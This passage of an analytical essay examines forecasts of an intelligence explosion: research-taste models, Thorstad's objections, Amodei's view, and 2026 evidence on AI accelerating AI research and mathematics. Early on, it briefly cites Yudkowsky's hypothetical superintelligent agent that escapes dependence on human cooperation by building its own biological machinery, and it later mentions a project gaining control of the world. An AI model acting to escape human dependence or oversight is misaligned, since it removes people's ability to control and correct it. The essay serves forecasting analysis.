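The formula assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same size, but Yudkowsky thinks it would shrink. He guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast would make progress perhaps 50 times as fast, because they would design smaller experiments that finish sooner. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's researchers by at most 5 times. Under the formula, the first guess means that thinking takes up 98 percent of the work, and a speed-up of 5 from computers would mean that computing takes up 80 percent. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so a 50-fold speed-up from faster thinking and a 5-fold speed-up from faster computers are compatible only if researchers can replace computing with thought.

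People who disagree about whether the record of high-IQ people limits a superintelligence probably disagree mainly about whether greater intelligence can reduce the need for experiments. The answer must differ between fields. A mathematician needs hardly any experiments, and a chemist can sometimes replace a hundred trials with ten well-chosen ones. But a five-year drug trial takes five years, however clever its designer, unless someone finds an earlier sign that the drug works.

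A superintelligence would also still be limited by its need for people's cooperation. Someone has to build the laboratory, approve the trial, volunteer as a patient and pay for it all. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that escapes this dependence by working out which protein will fold into a given shape, and so building its own biological machinery. Even that agent would need someone to make the first proteins.

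Contrary to Chollet, an essay in Nautilus suggests that science may already be reaching the genetic limits of human intelligence. It quotes Noam Chomsky, who said in 1983 that some of the brightest students at MIT were moving from physics to biology, perhaps because biology still had discoveries within human reach. The slowdown in physics fits that explanation, but it also fits the cost of the next particle accelerator, which is in the billions. More intelligence would speed physics up again if Chomsky was right, but would help much less if the obstacle is cost.

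### Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad leaves the high-IQ studies aside and attacks the claim that AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. In Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he is willing to grant, for argument's sake, that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it would then quickly become thousands of times more intelligent, for five reasons:

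- The claim is extraordinary. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18.
- Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- A single slow step can hold up the whole process, as in the formula above.
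- Physical limits intervene. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing brought only steady, linear gains.

Thorstad also rejects a similar argument to Hsu's, the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems. Chalmers cited the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. He gives no IQ scores to support this, and nobody could, because Turing's is unknown. But he is right to distinguish intelligence from skill at designing machines, since designing computers also takes interest, training and timing, as studies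 of high scorers suggest.

The objection about performance is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating its original version grow tenfold each decade. Neither Elo ratings nor IQs have a natural unit of ability, so linear growth on either scale cannot show that intelligence grows slowly. Thorstad asks people who believe in an intelligence explosion to say what they are measuring, a request that also applies to his own evidence. He suggests Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

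His point about scarce ideas has better support, but his main example also suggests a counterargument. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end a doubling took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. Over some 21 doublings, that is an increase of about 14 percent each time. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast forever. If AI systems did the research, though, doubling computing power could double the number of researchers, far more than the 14 percent increase required.

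Thorstad concedes that AI researchers might have more intelligence and memory than humans, learn faster and specialise less. But he argues that easy discoveries would run out for machines too, because their scarcity depends on the problems rather than on who works on them. Calculations for chips suggest that this alone would not stop the growth. Factories, energy and the size of atoms might stop it, since doubling the number of researchers does not double any of those.

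The five objections concern how quickly AI systems would improve, so if they all hold, a system could still surpass every human scientist, even if that took thirty years. Thorstad is right that a slower rise would give people more time to study the systems and react, and would make it harder for a single project to gain control of the world.

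## How AI forecasters use differences between human researchers

To predict when a superintelligence might arrive, forecasters need to know how much faster AI research would go with better researchers. Nobody can observe a researcher better than every human, so they start from the gap between ordinary and outstanding people, much as Hsu did with IQ. In a pilot survey, METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 8 AI experts and 10 people with strong forecasting records how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched the top human researchers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a numerical estimate of the gap between ordinary and outstanding researchers.

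### Research taste

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its model splits AI research into doing experiments and deciding which ones to do. The modellers call the second skill research taste, which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. They then multiply:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

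Throughput is the amount of experimental work a company gets done, and it depends on coding labour and computing power.

The median researcher at a leading AI company has a taste of 1 by definition. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, had a taste of 3.7, so an experiment they picked was worth 3.7 picked by the median researcher. The modellers assume that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5 (3.7^(1/3.1)).

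Taste matters so much in the model because computing power limits what extra labour can do. A common economic formula for two inputs that cannot fully replace each other is

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is −0.2 and computing stays at 1, output can never exceed 2⁵, or 32, even with unlimited labour. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for this case. But taste multiplies the result of such a formula, so choosing better experiments can raise output above the limit with the same computers.

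### Where the gap comes from

The number comes from a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 beforehand. Choosing experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else.

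They used the answer to estimate how much an AI that matched the best human researchers would speed up software progress:

| Change to the company's research staff | Effect on the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast, with the same computers | 7 times |
| There are also 30 times as many of them | 3 times |
| All are as good as the best | 2.5 times |
| They are near-copies of each other, so they share blind spots | Roughly halves it |
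| All four together | 26 times |

The 2.5 is the square root of the survey's gap (6.25), used instead of the full gap because a real company already employs some of its best people. Without that row, the total would be about 10.

Eight friends' guesses about two imaginary companies are weak evidence for a number that affects the forecast so much. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to the salaries of top researchers, but Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, notes that those salaries also pay for management and for knowledge of a rival's expensive experiments. The Epoch AI writer knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

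Luck probably inflates the gap as well. People identify the "best" researcher by past successes, and in studies of scientific careers much of the variation between one scientist's papers was random. If luck made up half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, a true factor of 1.9 would look like 3.7. The modellers also err in the other direction by averaging taste over the whole staff, although a few of the best people usually set the direction for everyone else.

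### How far the forecast moves

The gap between human researchers has its largest effect on whether AI research would speed itself up. The modellers measure an AI system's capability by its effective compute, the computing power that present-day methods would need to train an equally good system. Better software raises effective compute without new chips.

Suppose effective compute doubles. Let *m* be the number of times the AI's research taste doubles as a result, and let β be the number of times research effort must double to keep progress at the same pace, since good ideas get harder to find. If nothing improves except taste, each doubling of taste takes

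2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. When *m* is larger than β, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates by itself, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity.

In the median case of December 2025, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last, so β/*m* was about 1.26. *m* is proportional to the logarithm of the assumed human gap. The table changes the gap and holds everything else fixed. Its last column is for an AI twice as far above the best human, on a logarithmic scale, as the best is above the median. That is roughly how the modellers define a superintelligent AI researcher.

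| Gap between best and median researcher | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last | Taste of the superintelligent researcher (median human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (half of the gap is luck) | Nearly 3 times as long | 7 |
| 3.25 (survey, choosing experiments only) | 32% longer | 34 |
| 3.7 (December 2025) | 20% longer | 51 |
| 4 (August 2026) | 14% longer | 64 |
| 5.2 | The same | 141 |
| 6.25 (survey, all skills) | 7% shorter | 244 |

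The same eight answers produced two figures, one below the break-even point of 5.2 and one above it. Respondents who found it hard to separate choosing experiments from running them could easily have put the gap on either side of that point. When the modellers varied their inputs, the doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations. Even without a singularity driven by taste alone, many simulations reached superintelligence within several years, because computing power kept growing and AI took over the coding.

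The assumptions about AI itself matter at least as much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised the model in August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In response to a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his gap from 3.7 to 4 and his figure for how quickly AI systems gain taste from 2.1 to 2.3. Together those changes raise *m* by 16 percent, which would reduce the 20 percent in the formula to about 6 percent. Kokotajlo also uses a gap of 4, but his figure for how quickly they gain taste is 3. With those values and the same β, each doubling would be about 11 percent *shorter* than the last. The AI Futures Project also began to simulate the time it takes to train a new system, which slowed the forecast again.

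The model has no data above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people, because they see no sharp drop in returns at the top of the human range. Hsu extrapolated from SMPY's data in the same way, with the same weakness.

The slope is also much steeper in the Nobel model. In its middle version, one standard deviation of IQ multiplies the chance of a prize by 20, whereas in the AI Futures model one standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by 1.5. The models cover different populations and different outcomes, and a modest advantage on every experiment can become a very large advantage in the odds of a very rare event. The AI Futures model is about the average pace of software progress, so it can't be used to forecast breakthroughs in other sciences.

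### Amodei on marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the other sciences in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and what else does the task need? He imagined millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and listed what would hold it back:

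- experiments on cells, animals and people take a fixed time
- some fields have too little data, as particle physics does
- some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead
- laws, habits and people's reluctance to change slow things down
- physical laws set absolute limits.

He guessed that such a system could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speed-up, far less than one might expect from the number and speed of the copies, because of the listed limits.

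His main argument for expecting a speedup of as much as tenfold is that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries repeatedly, which he took to suggest skill rather than a long random search. He also argued that many of them could have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone saw how to use them for gene editing.

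Repeated success is fair evidence that scientists differ in some lasting way, but weaker evidence that they differ in intelligence, since one success makes the next easier. The CRISPR example is better evidence, because the discovery seems to have been delayed by the lack of an idea. But it is only one example, and people more readily remember discoveries delayed by the lack of an idea than those that had to wait for better instruments.

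### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the contrary view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products and adopting those products, each of which has its own speed limit. Developers have to learn from real-world use, where mistakes in medicine or driving can kill people, and organisations have to rearrange their work around the new tool. Factory owners took about 40 years to get large gains from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

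Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is the right thing to measure. In their view, people are powerful because of their tools and institutions, which they can keep improving with AI's help. They also think that in some tasks, such as predicting political events, trained people already perform near the limit of what is possible, so greater intelligence would help little.

In AI research itself, they see a different obstacle, which is that researchers crowd around popular ideas. The number of papers has grown exponentially without an obvious matching growth in progress, and neural networks were unfashionable for years before they took over the field. A million copies of one AI system might crowd even more. Kokotajlo and Lifland include this loss of diversity in their estimate, but they call their figure for it a wild guess.

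Amodei accepts most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor name. They disagree, as Chollet and Yudkowsky do, about how far greater intelligence could get around those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, and weakest for work that one company can do and use internally. An AI laboratory can adopt its own coding tool without anyone's permission, and a mathematical proof doesn't need a clinical trial. If Amodei is right, gains should therefore appear first in AI research and mathematics, and by late 2026 there was evidence from both fields.

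### Tests of AI systems' judgment

Researchers at Anthropic built a test called TASTE to measure research taste in AI systems directly. A model compares two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers prefer. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would score 77 percent. When the two proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 percent, but there were only 74 such pairs.

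P-Zero Research has studied tasks with verifiable results. According to the AI Futures Project, another Anthropic model, Opus 5, performed as well as human experts in P-Zero's preliminary results. Wenbo's blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a third comparison, at Anthropic, in which judges preferred Opus 4.7's suggestion for the next research step to the researcher's own in 50 percent of cases, and Mythos's in 60 percent.

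These results conflict less than they seem to. TASTE scores models on their agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgment would lose marks when it disagreed with them. P-Zero's tasks have right answers, and AI developers can train a system on such tasks far more easily than on open questions. None of the three tests measures whether the chosen experiment leads to anything important.

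In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 whole research questions from two unpublished machine learning conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Agents already beat experts at improving a known score that a program can check, but open-ended work also requires deciding which hypotheses to test and when to abandon an approach. Two case studies can't establish a success rate, and Opus 4.8 was no longer the newest model by the end of the year. The original authors may also have judged answers that differed from their own too harshly.

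### Mathematics

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For those, readers need only confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims to prove. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If other mathematicians confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the hypothesis, the proof would be a major achievement and would show that AI can contribute to mathematical work at that level, though it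 would not settle how much of the work was Alpöge's.

The 722 manuscripts are a list of successes, and a forecast also depends on how many problems the model tried. Feng and colleagues (2026) reported that number in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a study of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Their system attempted 700 that a database listed as open. It resolved 13, but 8 of those already had solutions in the literature, which leaves 5 apparently new solutions, or 1 in 140 attempts. That was in January 2026, and the rate for later systems must be higher.

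### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The evidence that moved forecasters most in 2026 came from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the speedup from AI was therefore five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025. All of them now expect an AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

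In August, by contrast, the authors had raised their estimate of the gap between human researchers and made other changes, but their forecast dates had barely moved. One measurement of AI at work shifted the dates more than a year of refining that estimate, which was based on eight people's opinions of their colleagues.

METR's estimate has a wide interval, and outsiders can't check all of it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that bears on whether the acceleration can continue. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

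The technology writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the year's evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies, where the tasks that AI completes reliably are much shorter than in benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark had implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not published figures of the same quality.

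Both could be right. A company can speed up its research by handing AI thousands of short tasks, even if no system can manage a long project alone. But people would still be choosing the projects, and the gain should level off once the short tasks are done. A single measurement of a twofold speed-up can't show whether progress is self-reinforcing. METR or someone else would have to measure the speed-up repeatedly and see whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures model now infers this partly from the gap between human researchers.

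### When direct measurement should take over

When an AI system can already attempt a task and someone can check the result, testing the system directly is better than inferring its ability from IQ or from eight researchers' opinions. Such tasks include proofs, most coding and small machine-learning experiments. Researchers could even measure the taste gap by giving people and AI systems the same list of possible experiments, running all of them, and comparing how valuable the chosen experiments were. Using trends in AI results to predict what a superintelligence could do still requires extrapolation, but at least it starts from AI systems rather than from humans.

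Direct tests are not yet good enough for research that takes months and has no agreed scoring method. For such research, the gap between human researchers is a reasonable placeholder, provided that forecasters show how much their predicted dates change between a gap of 2 and a gap of 6.

Human records remain useful for interpreting AI test scores. An AI's benchmark result resembles an IMO score, since both come from hard problems with known answers, and only 1 in 470 of the IMO contestants from 1981 to 2000 won a Fields Medal. But human success rates do not carry over to AI, because owners can copy an AI system, so it escapes many of the limits on a human career. Forecasters would need the AI's own success rate, from reports that give the number of attempts as well as successes.

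People have also had long practice at judging which discoveries matter, but it is still slow. Nobel committees have often waited decades to recognize a new drug target or a new theory in physics, and nobody has found a faster method that they trust. Counting manuscripts has the same fault as counting patents. A proof of a famous conjecture can be judged sooner, because mathematicians agreed beforehand that it would be important.
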